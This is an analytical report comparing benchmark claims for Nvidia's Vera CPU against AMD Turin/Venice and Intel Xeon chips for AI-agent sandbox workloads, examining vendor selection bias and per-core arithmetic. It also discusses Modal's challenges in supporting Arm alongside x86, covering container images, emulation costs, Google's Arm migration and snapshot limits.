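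Coutand may have made an honest mistake. DeepInfra calls Intel the "best measured x86" when discussing instructions per cycle, because it had no count for AMD, and a hurried reader could have applied that phrase to the headline figure. The error makes Vera's lead over its strongest rival look much larger than it was, so Coutand's version would mislead a buyer choosing between Vera and Turin.

### Prime Intellect's comparison with AMD

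Prime Intellect ran what it calls realistic sandbox workloads for reinforcement learning and found that Vera had, on average, 30% more throughput per CPU than AMD's Zen 5. Vera used two threads per core, which raised its throughput by about 20%. The AMD server came from Amazon's cloud and offered only physical cores, so it had no second thread. With one thread per core on both chips, the lead would have been much smaller:

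1.30 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.08

The 30% figure is right for someone who rents that type of server from Amazon, because they cannot turn on a second thread. An owner of an AMD server can turn one on, which might recover much of the difference.

Prime Intellect does not name the AMD model. The Zen 5 server that Moore and colleagues rented from Amazon had 96 cores, and if Prime Intellect used the same kind, Vera's lead per core with one thread each would be

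1.08 × 96 ÷ 88 ≈ 1.18

That is very close to DeepInfra's 1.2. The match may be partly coincidence, because Prime Intellect runs its sandboxes as virtual machines, and DeepInfra found a larger lead over AMD, 1.5, with virtual machines.

Prime Intellect also measured how long a core waits for data while other cores are using memory heavily. Vera's waiting time stayed low and almost flat as memory use grew, and it was lower than AMD's. Vera was clearly ahead when 10 to 60 sandboxes were using memory at once, the range Prime Intellect expects on a busy chip. This supports the idea that memory helps Vera under load, but it doesn't show how much, because the test program was written to use memory heavily and most agents' commands are not. Prime Intellect has published the test's code, so outsiders can repeat it.

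Prime Intellect works closely with Nvidia. It serves models with Nvidia's software, plans to offer its sandboxes on Vera, and has been adapting its sandbox system to the chip. It mentions no similar work for AMD, so some of the 30% could come from software that is better tuned for Vera.

### Perplexity's test-suite job

Perplexity's task most resembles a coding agent's ordinary work. According to Nvidia, Perplexity copied a code repository and ran its tests in sandboxes. Vera finished about 1.5 times as fast, and when many sandboxes started at once, they were ready up to 1.9 times as fast. Nate Kupp, the Perplexity vice-president responsible for infrastructure, gave Nellis the same 1.5 figure in July, comparing Vera with "traditional CPUs".

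Those CPUs were the ones Perplexity already used. Futurum Group describes the baseline as the company's x86 production environment, and The Next Web's *Perplexity signs up for Nvidia’s Vera CPU* also refers to the processors Perplexity had been using. They could be several years old or, like DeepInfra's production server, have settings that suit other work. The result helps Perplexity decide whether to replace those machines, but it is much weaker evidence of how Vera compares with a new Intel or AMD server.

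The 1.5 figure also seems high compared with Modal's finding that Vera's lead on single tasks was small and inconsistent. An older x86 chip or a heavier load could explain the difference, but Nvidia does not report how many jobs Perplexity ran at once.

### Daytona's start-up times

Daytona measured how long many sandboxes take to come online, which Modal did not measure. Coutand reports that 1,000 sandboxes were online in 10.8 seconds on Vera and 88.4 seconds on an x86 machine, 8.2 times as long. Daytona advises customers in its documentation to create one sandbox for each user, task or agent, so a large customer may well need 1,000.

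A lead of 8.2 is too large for faster cores alone to explain. DeepInfra's figures show how far the chip might account for it. Suppose that launching a program in a virtual machine takes 12 times as long as normal on x86 and 6 times as long on Vera, in line with DeepInfra's finding that Arm pays about half the penalty. If Vera is also 1.76 times as fast without virtual machines, its total lead is

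1.76 × 12 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.5

Something else must account for the remaining factor of more than two. The x86 machine may have been old or short of memory, or its sandboxes may have queued for a shared resource, as Modal's once did for a Linux kernel lock. Coutand doesn't name the x86 chip or the type of sandbox, so the 8.2 is not a sound basis for predicting anyone else's results.

Coutand also reports that Vera completed 12.7 jobs per second with 2,000 sandboxes running. There is no x86 figure to compare it with, but it does say something about the load. If every sandbox was working on a job, the average job took

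2,000 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 157 seconds

Daytona's blog, *Dotfiles Insider*, lists its post on the test as "When 2,000 Agents Share One CPU". One Vera chip has 88 cores, so each job can have used at most about 7 seconds of core time (88 cores ÷ 12.7 jobs per second). Each job took more than two and a half minutes, so the sandboxes spent at least 95% of that time waiting. If they were waiting for a model, this is normal for agents and the chip handled the load well. If they were waiting for a free core, few customers would accept the delay.

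### Why the leads differ so much

DeepInfra's test shows most clearly how the choice of baseline affects the result. Vera's lead ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 times depending on the rival chip, even though the Vera chip, the task and the unit of measurement stayed the same.

The results agree fairly well when sorted by rival chip. Vera led AMD's Zen 5 by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 in DeepInfra's measurements and 1.3 in Prime Intellect's. It led Intel's Granite Rapids by a factor of 1.33 to 1.78 in DeepInfra's measurements and up to 2 in Modal's. Phoronix's reviews show the same pattern, with Vera 55% ahead of a large Granite Rapids chip but only 10% ahead of an AMD Turin, according to Wccftech.

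These results allow a rough estimate of the AMD figure that is missing from Modal's announcement. In DeepInfra's test without virtual machines, Turin took 35 milliseconds where Granite Rapids took 51. If the two chips compared in the same way on Modal's tasks, a twofold lead over Granite Rapids would mean a lead over Turin of

2 × 35 ÷ 51 ≈ 1.4

The estimate based on the times with virtual machines is about 1.7. It is crude, because it applies the ratio from one kind of step to a mixture of tasks and assumes equal numbers of cores. But it suggests that the twofold lead over current AMD chips reported in some headlines is unlikely.

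A large lead can also nearly disappear when chips are compared per core. AMD estimates that its 192-core Turin is 2.37 times as fast as Vera on a set of general server workloads, according to Wccftech's *AMD Says EPYC Turin Already Crushes NVIDIA Vera by 2.37x*. Turin has more than twice as many cores as Vera, so it is only about 1.09 times as fast per core.

### What early access does to the published results

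Nvidia influenced who could test Vera first. DeepInfra was one of a "select group of collaborators" with early access, according to StorageNewsletter. The press release includes praise from an Nvidia director. Prime Intellect tested the chip as a partner months before the public could buy it. Futurum Group wrote in July that nearly every number in Nvidia's case came from Nvidia or a partner.

Selective publication can bias the record even if every company measures carefully and reports honestly. Suppose ten companies test a chip and find that it performs 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.2 times as well as a rival. The average is 1.4, but if the five companies with the lowest results don't publish, the published average is 1.7. A company may withhold a poor result because it wants early access to the next chip or priority for GPUs, or because it finds the result too dull to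 write up. Nvidia can then select again when it decides which results to promote, and all six in Coutand's list favour Vera.

The choice of testers also matters, because Nvidia has the most reason to give Vera early to companies whose work suits it. That favors companies that run agents over those whose programs depend on wide vector arithmetic, where Vera did badly in the Bristol tests.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia required these four companies to publish only good news. DeepInfra seems to have had some freedom, since its post reported the narrow lead over AMD and it argued that isolation software is a bigger problem than the CPU. DeepInfra also chose its main measure in advance, so it could not pick a more favorable one after seeing the results. But readers would probably never have heard of the test if Vera had lost.

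Nvidia lists Modal's result with the others, so it belongs to the same group. But since late October, anyone has been able to rent a standalone Vera server from Oracle, so companies can now test one without special access from Nvidia. If ordinary customers get much lower results than the early testers did, selection bias would be a likely reason.

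## Tests by independent reviewers and by the chipmakers

Hardware reviewers have tested Vera on more kinds of programs and against more chips than the agent companies did. Nvidia and AMD have also published figures, each showing its own chip well ahead. Converting the results to the same unit removes part of the disagreement. Much of the rest comes from the choice of programs and from AMD's estimates for a chip it had not run.

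### Phoronix's first test

Larabel (2026) published the first public test of Vera, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, on Phoronix on 26 May. According to Wccftech, one Vera chip was on average 55% faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, 10% faster than AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F and 63% faster than Nvidia's own Grace. These averages are geometric means of the ratios from all the tests, which prevents any single program with large numbers from dominating.

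Nvidia controlled much of the test. Larabel ran tests that Nvidia had selected, at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera CPU tested in common Linux benchmarks*. Cozma and Lam add that Larabel had one day with a pre-production system. Nvidia did not allow power measurements, so the test produced no performance-per-watt results. The 450 watts that Nvidia quotes beside the results is the chip's rated power.

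The permitted tests included compiling code, compressing files, converting video, and running Python, Java and databases. Agents run programs like these, and Modal's test also includes compilation. Vera compiled a standard Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest time Phoronix had measured. Nvidia says Vera is twice as fast per core on that task as a 128-core processor, which works out to about 1.4 times as fast per chip (2 × 88 ÷ 128).

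The comparison with AMD looks different per core:

1.10 × 64 ÷ 88 = 0.80

Each core of the EPYC 9575F therefore did about 25% more work than a Vera core. This is only a rough guide to core speed, because some desktop-style tests cannot keep 64 cores busy, let alone 128. Such tests make a chip with many slower cores look worse than it would on a full sandbox host, where another program is always waiting to run. This probably affected the Xeon most.

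### Power and clock speeds in October

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, this time in a two-chip server and with power measurements. It ran scientific programs such as OpenFOAM and the weather model WRF. The table is based on ServerNews' account, *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026).

| Two-chip server | Cores | Memory | Peak clock | Power of both chips |
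|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 176 | LPDDR5X-9600 | 3.2–3.3 GHz | 842 W on average, 1,044 W at peak |
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 128 | DDR5-6400 | 5.0 GHz | Slightly more than Vera |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 256 | DDR5-6400 | 4.3 GHz | About the same as Vera |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 256 | MRDIMM-8800 | 3.9 GHz | Nearly 1,000 W |

Vera had the best average, and its clearest wins were on programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth. TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reports that Vera also led on performance per watt in several measurements, while AMD won some of the tests.

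The power readings are probably more useful to an operator than the rankings, because few AI agents run workloads like weather simulation. Each Vera chip drew about 421 watts on average, close to its rating and about as much as an EPYC 9755. A data centre short of electricity could therefore run roughly as many Vera chips as EPYC 9755s, and would save power only if each Vera chip did more work.

One possible explanation for Modal's result is that Intel's cores slow down more than Vera's as more of them are in use. The Xeon's clock speed peaks at 3.9 gigahertz and Vera's at about 3.3, so the Xeon's has more room to drop. But peak speeds don't measure how fast the chips run with every core busy, and the explanation remains unconfirmed.

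### The Tom's Hardware review

On 30 October, Tom's Hardware published a review of standalone Vera against EPYC Turin and Granite Rapids-AP. Its tests covered SPEC CPU, Python and AI, memory and compression, Java, databases and cryptography, scientific computing and compilation, and video encoding and rendering. Vera topped the Python results and had more memory bandwidth than any rival. Roach, who wrote the review, had reported two days earlier that Vera had a very large bandwidth lead over a server with two Xeon 6 chips.

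Python performance is a good indicator for agent hosts, because so much agent software uses Python. Roach concludes that Nvidia's claims have substance, but doubts that anyone designed a chip for a shift in demand that began six months ago. Roach also points out that no standard benchmark yet measures how much a CPU contributes to an agent's whole job. Reviewers have to combine other benchmarks instead, and chipmakers can choose the ones that suit their chips.

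### Nvidia's SPEC scores

SPEC CPU is an industry-standard collection of real programs, including compilers and interpreters. Its "rate" version runs many copies of each program at once and measures total throughput, so its workload somewhat resembles that of a busy server. In July Nvidia published results for the 2026 edition, in which two Vera chips scored 925 and two 128-core EPYC 9755s scored 898. Quartz reports that Nvidia compiled the programs for both systems with the same free compiler, GNU 15.2.

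A lead of 3% is hardly the dominance that Nvidia advertises. Per core, it becomes

(925 ÷ 176) ÷ (898 ÷ 256) ≈ 1.5

ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* argues that the EPYC 9755 was a convenient rival, because AMD sells faster-clocked Turins for single tasks and 192-core Turins for throughput. Other published results for the EPYC 9755 exceed 1,000 with AMD's own compiler, and some dense Turin servers score over 1,200. Nvidia's choice of compiler is defensible, since most programs in a sandbox are built with ordinary compilers, but the compiler evidently changes the score by more than the 3% that separates the two chips.

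With a single thread, Vera beat the EPYC 9755 on every integer program, and would still have won if AMD's clock had been 20% faster. Vera's lead shrank as the chips filled up, whereas Modal saw the opposite against Granite Rapids. One reason is that the AMD server had 80 more cores. Another may be that AMD gains more from running a second thread on each core. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* found that the second thread added 32–33% to performance on AMD's Zen 5 and 29–32% on Intel's Xeon 6. Published gains on Vera are mostly between 10% and 20%. If agents' programs behave the same way, threading should narrow Vera's lead on a full host, so Modal's result needs some other explanation.

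NVIDIA claims a larger lead, 1.8-fold, for sandboxes under full load, and DeepInfra set out to check that figure. On the complete SPEC suite, Vera scores 1.03 times as high as the EPYC 9755 per server and 1.5 times as high per core, so a figure of 1.8 requires either a different test or a selection of programs that suit Vera.

Cozma and Lam object to the selection, complaining that Nvidia's white paper takes four components of SPEC CPU and renames them "agentic benchmarks". The components that Nvidia highlights on its developer site include a compiler, a static analyser (which checks code without running it) and Python, all of which a coding agent might well use. But SPEC runs them without containers, and with little of the process launching and file access that make up much of an agent's session. Nvidia could also see all the scores before it decided which four to call agentic.

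### Venice, with the same scores and two winners

AMD introduced Venice, the successor to Turin, in July. The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* reports AMD's claim that this chip has 2.2 times Vera's throughput on SPEC CPU 2026. Nvidia claims that Vera has up to 1.5 times the per-core performance of Venice.

Both claims start from nearly the same numbers. In a note to its claim, NVIDIA gives Venice a total score of 2,070, which appears to be for two 256-core chips:

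2,070 ÷ 925 ≈ 2.2 in Venice's favour, per chip

(925 ÷ 176) ÷ (2,070 ÷ 512) ≈ 1.3 in Vera's favour, per core

Nvidia gets from 1.3 to "up to 1.5" by using only its four components. It had no Venice scores for them, so it assumed Venice's scores would vary across the suite in the same proportions as Turin's. For instance, if Turin's score on the compiler test were 90% of its overall score, Nvidia would give Venice 90% of 2,070. This assumption is weak because Venice has nearly three times Turin's memory bandwidth per chip and, in the dense models, twice the shared cache per core, so programs that depend on memory should improve more than the rest.

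AMD also claims that Venice is 1.2 times as fast as Vera per core, but this is for a 96-core model with a high clock speed, not the 256-core one. AMD used 600 watts for both Venice designs, although the 96-core models on its list are rated at 300 to 500 watts and Vera is rated at 450. A customer who runs the 96-core chip at its normal setting may see a smaller lead.

The table converts the main results to both units. A figure above 1 means that Vera is faster.

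| Rival | Cores | Test | Vera's lead per chip | Vera's lead per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | Phoronix, May | 1.55 | 2.25 |
| AMD EPYC 9575F (Turin) | 64 | Phoronix, May | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Turin) | 128 | SPEC CPU 2026, same compiler | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| AMD dense Turin | 192 | SPEC CPU 2026, AMD's compiler | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | SPEC CPU 2026 | 0.45 | 1.30 |
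| AMD Venice, high clock speed | 96 | SPEC CPU 2026, AMD's claim | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The dense Turin row is based on an assumed score of exactly 1,200 for two 192-core chips. Vera falls between AMD's dense chips, which do more total work with slower cores, and its high-frequency chips, which have faster cores. The large Granite Rapids chip is the only rival here that clearly trails Vera in both total work and speed per core.

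### How AMD arrived at 2.37 and 3.30

Two weeks after Phoronix's first test, AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) put the 192-core EPYC 9965, a Turin chip, at 2.37 times Vera's throughput and Venice at 3.30 times, for a rack of servers limited to 100 kilowatts. AMD argues that because customers have limited power and cooling for their racks, they cannot tell from a single chip's speed how much work they can get done. That is a reasonable way to plan a data centre if the figures for each server are sound.

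AMD had not run a Vera server. Its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) describes the calculation. AMD multiplied its older measurements of a server with two Grace chips on six programs by 1.63, Vera's average lead over Grace in Phoronix's test. It then estimated the power of each server and how many would fit in the rack. For Venice, AMD scaled up from Turin by a factor of about 1.7.

The rack figures can be split into three factors, each relative to Vera. The last two columns repeat the calculation using the SPEC CPU 2026 scores instead of AMD's estimates of server performance.

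| Factor | Turin, AMD's estimate | Venice, AMD's estimate | Turin, SPEC CPU 2026 | Venice, SPEC CPU 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores per chip | 2.18 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Work per core | 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Servers per rack | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Work per rack | 2.37 | 3.30 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The 2.37 figure compares racks, and the rack holds 15% fewer Turin servers than Vera servers. After adjusting for that and for the ratio of cores per chip, each AMD Turin core has to do 1.28 times the work of a Vera core. Adjusting only for cores per chip gives 1.09, which understates AMD's lead.

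In the SPEC scores, by contrast, each Turin core does 40% less work than a Vera core. Some of that gap comes from the choice of programs. AMD's six are an older edition of SPEC CPU, a Java server, a web server, two in-memory data stores and a database. Turin's lead per rack ranges from 1.60 on SPEC to 2.93 on Java. Web servers and databases matter to companies that run agents, but they account for little of the work inside a coding agent's sandbox. Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* describes AMD's tests as general data-centre tasks that the company presents as agentic.

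Multiplying everything by 1.63 adds more uncertainty because Vera's improvement over Grace varied by program. The Bristol researchers measured an average factor of 1.89 on scientific applications, which would lower AMD's 2.37 to about 2.0.

The Intel figure is the best reason to doubt AMD's model. AMD puts the Xeon 6980P at 1.46 times Vera's performance per rack, or about 1.7 times per server. Phoronix measured Vera as 1.55 times as fast as the same Xeon, in the review from which AMD took its 1.63 figure. The two results differ by a factor of 2.7. Different programs could explain much of this gap, but the model reverses a clear Vera lead, so it needs checking on a real Vera server.

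AMD may have understated Turin's lead by assuming that a Turin server needs 18% more power than a Vera server. The rack figures in AMD's *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic AI Era* imply only about 4% more. At 4%, Turin's SPEC performance per rack would rise from 1.1 to about 1.25 times Vera's. That ratio would probably drop again if the tests used the same compiler for both chips.

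AMD calls the results estimates for "directional comparison", and HotHardware notes in *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* that there was little data for either Vera or Venice. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* that an AMD executive was "very happy" when Nvidia's own scores came out in July, and had expected a smaller AMD lead. Yet AMD's projection for the older SPEC edition implied that a Venice server would be 3.4 times as fast as a Vera server, whereas on the new edition it was 2.2 times as fast.

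### AMD's replay of agent sessions

AMD has also run a test much closer to Modal's, though without Vera. For *Agentic AI* (2026), AMD's engineers gave tasks to a leading AI model, recorded the commands it issued and replayed them in the same order with no model running. The replay covered five kinds of work: software development, data compression, security, image processing and preparing documents for search. AMD ran all five together, added sessions until throughput stopped rising, and held each load for three minutes.

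| Chip | Cores | Throughput per chip (Xeon 6980P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P (Granite Rapids) | 128 | 1.00 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Turin) | 128 | 1.30 |
| Amazon Graviton5 (Arm) | 192 | 1.41 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 192 | 1.67 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 2.50 |

These are measurements, so they deserve more weight than the rack model, but AMD chose the workloads and set up the machines. The image and document tasks repeat the same arithmetic on many values, which suits AMD's wide vector units. AMD also gave the Xeon ordinary DDR5-6400 memory, while Phoronix's Xeon had memory with a 38% higher data rate.

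The results allow a second rough estimate of how Vera would compare with Turin in Modal's test. If Modal's Intel machine used the Xeon 6980P and Vera had twice its throughput per chip, Vera would score 2.0 in the table, 20% above the EPYC 9965 and 20% below Venice. If Vera instead had twice the throughput per core, as Coutand reported, it would score only 1.4, slightly ahead of the EPYC 9755 and well behind the EPYC 9965. Both scores are probably too high, because Modal reported Vera's maximum lead and AMD compared each chip at its best load.

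### Intel's newer chips

Intel appears not to have answered Nvidia's or AMD's figures directly, but Futurum's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* argues that AMD picked the wrong Intel chip for its comparison. For throughput, Intel sells the Xeon 6+, which has 288 smaller, more efficient cores. It has also announced a rack with 36,864 of these cores, compared with the roughly 27,000 cores that AMD advertised for a Turin rack in June.

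Intel claims up to 150,000 agents for such a rack, or about four per core. AMD's "agents per rack" figures are counts of hardware threads, according to the footnotes to its portfolio sheet. Such a count treats slow and fast threads as equal, so it cannot show whether the agents on a full rack finish their work in a reasonable time. Phoronix's tests, Nvidia's SPEC comparison and AMD's replay leave out the 288-core chip, whose small cores could do well or badly on agents' short bursts of work.

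### What this means for a buyer

Modal's comparison with Granite Rapids is most useful to a company that already runs Granite Rapids and is deciding whether to replace it. For anyone choosing a new chip, Granite Rapids is a weak baseline. In AMD's replay, the EPYC 9965 had 67% more throughput than the Xeon 6980P, and its list price is 14% lower ($11,988 against $13,955). A buyer could get much of the improvement Modal found without leaving x86. Even if AMD's choice of tasks exaggerates the lead by half, the EPYC 9965 would still be the better purchase.

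The choice between Vera and Turin is closer and depends on what limits the buyer. For a company that rents by the core, the relevant measure is work per core, where Vera beats the large Turins by a factor of 1.5 or more on SPEC. If power or space is the limit, the dense Turin has a small advantage on the same scores. If users mostly wait for one long chain of commands, Vera's fast cores are attractive, but so is the EPYC 9575F, which has 24 fewer cores and was only 10% behind in Phoronix's test.

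The comparison is harder because Nvidia has not published a price for Vera. In the more favourable version of the estimate above, a Vera chip would do 1.2 times the work of an EPYC 9965, so it would match the EPYC's throughput per dollar at about $14,400. In the less favourable version, it would have to cost less than $10,000 to match it. Buyers also have to pay for memory and the rest of the server, while companies that rent can compare hourly rates.

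Venice changes the throughput ranking. Its SPEC score per chip is more than twice Vera's, and its list price is $14,904. In early October TweakPC still described it as forthcoming, so a buyer should check when servers will arrive. The AMD chip most similar to Vera is Verano, which has up to 72 cores and the same low-power type of memory. Tom's Hardware expects it in the second half of 2027. A company that needs more sandboxes before then would do best to rent a Vera server and a Turin server for a few days, replay its own agents' commands on both, and raise the load until the tasks become too slow for its customers.

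## Moving to Arm while keeping Intel and AMD servers

Modal can't yet move its customers' code to a Vera server. Its Sandboxes run on x86 processors, and EconoTimes reports that the company must adapt its infrastructure and image-building system to support Arm. Modal can port its own software on its own schedule, but it did not write its customers' programs, and an AI agent may choose some of them only after the Sandbox has started.

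### Building images for two instruction sets

A container image holds text and compiled programs. Text, such as Python source code, is the same on every processor, but each compiled program, including the Python interpreter that reads that code, works with only one instruction set. If a scheduler sends an x86 container to an Arm host, the program fails as soon as it starts, with a message such as "exec format error", according to Jamet and Bernabeu, engineers at the classified-advertising company Adevinta.

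The usual solution is a multi-platform image, which Docker's documentation describes as a list whose entries each point to the files for one type of processor. When a host downloads the image, Docker selects the files that match the host's processor. A customer's code could therefore keep using the same Python image name, and Intel and Vera hosts would each receive a version that works.

Modal does not offer this choice for images that customers bring from elsewhere. Modal's *Using existing images* requires them to be built for "linux/amd64", the common name for 64-bit x86, which covers both Intel and AMD chips. How hard this is to change depends on where an image comes from. Many customers describe their image in code, for example by naming a base image and a list of packages to install. Modal could rerun those steps on an Arm machine and store both results. Adding Arm support is harder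 for a finished image from a customer's own registry, because Modal has the compiled files but may not have the instructions that produced them.

Uber's *Adopting Arm at Scale* describes a plan that began in 2023 to add Arm machines to a mostly x86 fleet. The Stack reports that Uber had 5,000 services tightly tied to x86 and moved them workload by workload. The project had seven phases, which included making the software on each host work on Arm, building images for both instruction sets, and setting up the deployment system to account for where each image could run. Uber's engineers used a compiler that can produce Arm programs on an x86 machine, but they had trouble with old container images when they began building services in bulk.

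### Packages and programs without an Arm version

A package written entirely in Python, such as the httpx library in Pydantic's example, needs no Arm version. Packages for numerical work usually include compiled parts, so their developers publish a separate file for each type of processor, and the installer picks the right one. If there is no Arm file, the installer may try to compile the package from source, which takes much longer and fails if the image lacks a compiler.

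For an agent, this could turn a five-second installation into one that takes minutes, and a training attempt with a 30-second limit would then fail. The CPU would also have much more work to do when demand on the host already tends to spike.

Most widely used open-source software should already have an Arm version. Such software can adapt quickly to new instruction sets. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) notes that 98% of the packages in the Linux distribution Debian build for RISC-V, a much newer instruction set than Arm that Debian adopted officially only in 2023. But a package that builds may still have bugs or run slowly, and the remaining 2% could include something a customer needs.

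Closed-source programs are harder to move because only the vendor can recompile them. If the vendor offers no Arm version, the customer can replace the program, keep it on an x86 server, or run it on Arm through an emulator, which translates x86 instructions into Arm instructions as the program runs.

Emulation can easily cost more than Vera gains. A program that does a lot of calculation often runs several times slower under an emulator. Suppose Vera has twice the throughput of an x86 host on ordinary Arm programs and costs 1.5 times as much. An emulated program then has to keep at least three-quarters of its normal speed for Vera to break even:

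2 × 0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 1

If emulation halves the speed, the same work costs 50% more on the Vera host than on the x86 host. Emulation is therefore better for a small x86-only tool that an Arm job calls occasionally than for a job's main program. When Google moved to Arm, it recompiled its programs rather than translating any of them, because recompiling is most likely to produce fast code.

### What Google had to change

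Google has documented the largest such migration in detail. Christopher and colleagues at the company analysed 38,156 code changes that made its server software run on Arm as well as x86. They used a language model to sort the changes into categories, which the table combines into broader groups.

| Type of change | Number of changes | Share of changes | Share of lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release settings | 32,204 | 84% | 19% |
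| Tools, monitoring, documentation and clean-up | 2,840 | 7% | 62% |
| Tests | 1,579 | 4% | 7% |
| Settings for running jobs and managing machines | 1,138 | 3% | 8% |
| Program code | 378 | 1% | 3% |

Changing the code was much easier than Google's engineers had expected. Most of the changes were tiny, and software generated 84% of them. A typical change added one line that made the build system produce an Arm release too.

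The 1% figure probably understates the effort that went into program code, because an engineer can spend days on a fault and then fix it in two lines. Memory-ordering faults can be like this. For example, one thread may write a result and then set a flag to mark the result as ready. On x86, other cores always see the two writes in that order, but on Arm another core may see the flag first and read an old result, unless the programmer has explicitly asked for the order. Such a program can work for years on x86 and fail occasionally on Arm. Google needed only 12 changes of this kind, partly because it already ran tools that detect such mistakes.

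Tests also caused problems. Some checked that a calculation gave exactly the same decimal result as before, although compilers for x86 and Arm can round slightly differently. Others had time or memory limits that suited x86. This could matter more for Modal's training customers than it did for Google, because their tests determine a model's reward. If half the attempts at a task run on x86 and half on Vera, an overly strict test could accept an answer on one and reject the same answer on the other. Running all the attempts at one task on the same type of host would be a sensible precaution.

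Each Google package went through five steps:

1. Engineers fixed the builds and tests that failed on Arm.
2. They added Arm to the automatic tests that run after every change.
3. They set the package to produce releases for both instruction sets.
4. They ran the new release on some Arm machines and checked its speed and stability.
5. They let the scheduler use Arm machines for normal production work.

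In the fourth step, a monitoring system called CHAMP gradually raises the share of a job that runs on Arm. If crashes or errors become much more common than on x86, CHAMP takes the job off Arm, reports the fault to its owners and tries again after 30 days. Google rolled back 1.8% of one large group of applications during early testing and less than 0.8% in the final phase.

By October 2025 Google had ported about 30,000 packages to Arm. A December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) puts the total at roughly 60,000, which account for around 75% of Google's server CPU cycles. In October 2025, the AI agent Google uses for the remaining repairs could fix 30% of the failures in a test set drawn from past changes. With newer models, it can fix 73.5%.

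Google keeps nearly all its code in one place, can rebuild every program from source and has tests for most of it. Modal has those advantages only for its own software. But Google was trying to move more than 100,000 applications, and the 50 largest accounted for only about 60% of its computing. If a few AI labs account for much of Modal's sandbox use, Modal could help each lab move by hand, as Google did with its largest databases, and leave everyone else on x86. Modal has not published how its usage is split among customers.

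### Why a snapshot cannot change instruction sets

Modal can save a running Sandbox as a memory snapshot and resume it later. The snapshot copies everything, including programs that are partway through their work. For each process, it includes the memory, open files and registers, which are small slots inside a core that hold the values the core is working on (Belotti, 2025, *Memory Snapshots*). To resume the Sandbox, a host loads the snapshot and continues from the next instruction.

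An Arm core can't resume an x86 snapshot. All the compiled code in the saved memory, including the next instruction to run, is x86 code. The registers don't match either, because the two instruction sets have different numbers of them and use them differently. Recompiling the program for Arm doesn't convert the saved state of a half-finished x86 calculation into the equivalent Arm state.

Snapshots can fail even between two x86 hosts. Many programs check once, at startup, which optional instructions the processor supports, and then use the fastest method available. If Modal takes a snapshot after that check, the restored program may use an instruction that the new host lacks. Belotti gives the example of an Amazon server type that lacks the pclmulqdq instruction and therefore cannot accept snapshots from hosts that have it. Modal's scheduler has to match each snapshot to a compatible host,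 so Modal may store several snapshots of the same program.

gVisor, the isolation software that Modal uses, lets an operator hide some of a processor's optional features from the programs inside, according to its *Checkpoint/Restore* documentation. If hosts with the same instruction set show only the features they all share, a snapshot from one can resume on another. A gVisor developer suggested this method before it existed, in a discussion started by Hwang (2024), *Cross-Host Checkpoint Incompatibility Taxonomy*, and added that the gVisor version and the base image must match too. The method can't help between x86 and Arm because the two have no instructions in common.

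Vera hosts could still save and resume their own Sandboxes. In reply to Chenwei (2025), *gVisor checkpoint/restore architecture limitation*, a gVisor developer confirmed that the feature works on Arm and that the project tests it there. However, gVisor does not support saving GPU state on Arm.

The effect on Modal's scheduling may be modest at first. According to Modal's *Snapshots*, a Sandbox's memory snapshot can already resume only on exactly the same type of server, which sometimes causes delays. The snapshots also expire after seven days, so Modal would not have to keep x86 servers for years just to resume them. But programs that move to Vera would start without any snapshots. Belotti found that a simple program loading the AI library PyTorch took about 5 seconds to start normally and about 1 second from a snapshot, so the first starts on Vera could be noticeably slower.

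Modal also offers filesystem snapshots, which save a Sandbox's files but not its running programs. Modal treats these snapshots as images, and they contain any compiled programs the customer installed. If a snapshot were moved to Vera, an agent's notes and source code would work, but its installed packages might need replacing. These snapshots last 30 days by default, and customers can keep them indefinitely.

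### Why Modal wants both kinds of server

Bernhardsson told Reuters, according to EconoTimes, that Modal would use whichever hardware performs best for a given job. He gives no other reason in the coverage for keeping Intel and AMD chips in service alongside Vera.

The tests give good support for running each program on the chip where it performs best, because Vera's lead depended heavily on the load, the rival chip and the program. However, "performs best" could mean the shortest task time, the most tasks per server or the lowest cost per task, and the best chip can depend on which measure is used.

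Modal may have other reasons for keeping x86 servers that it has not given publicly. The most obvious is compatibility, since without x86 hosts Modal would lose any customers whose programs exist only for x86.

Modal's existing servers are another likely reason to keep x86. If Modal has committed to rent x86 hosts for another year, it pays for them whether or not it uses them. Suppose it has 1,000 x86 hosts and moves 60% of the work to Vera hosts that have twice the throughput and cost 1.5 times as much. It needs 300 Vera hosts, which cost as much as 450 x86 hosts, so its total bill rises by 45% while 600 x86 hosts sit idle. It would do better to keep using the old hosts and add Vera hosts as demand grows. If demand doubles and all the extra work can run on Arm, 500 Vera hosts can handle it for the price of 750 x86 hosts, and the whole fleet costs 12.5% less than 2,000 x86 hosts would.

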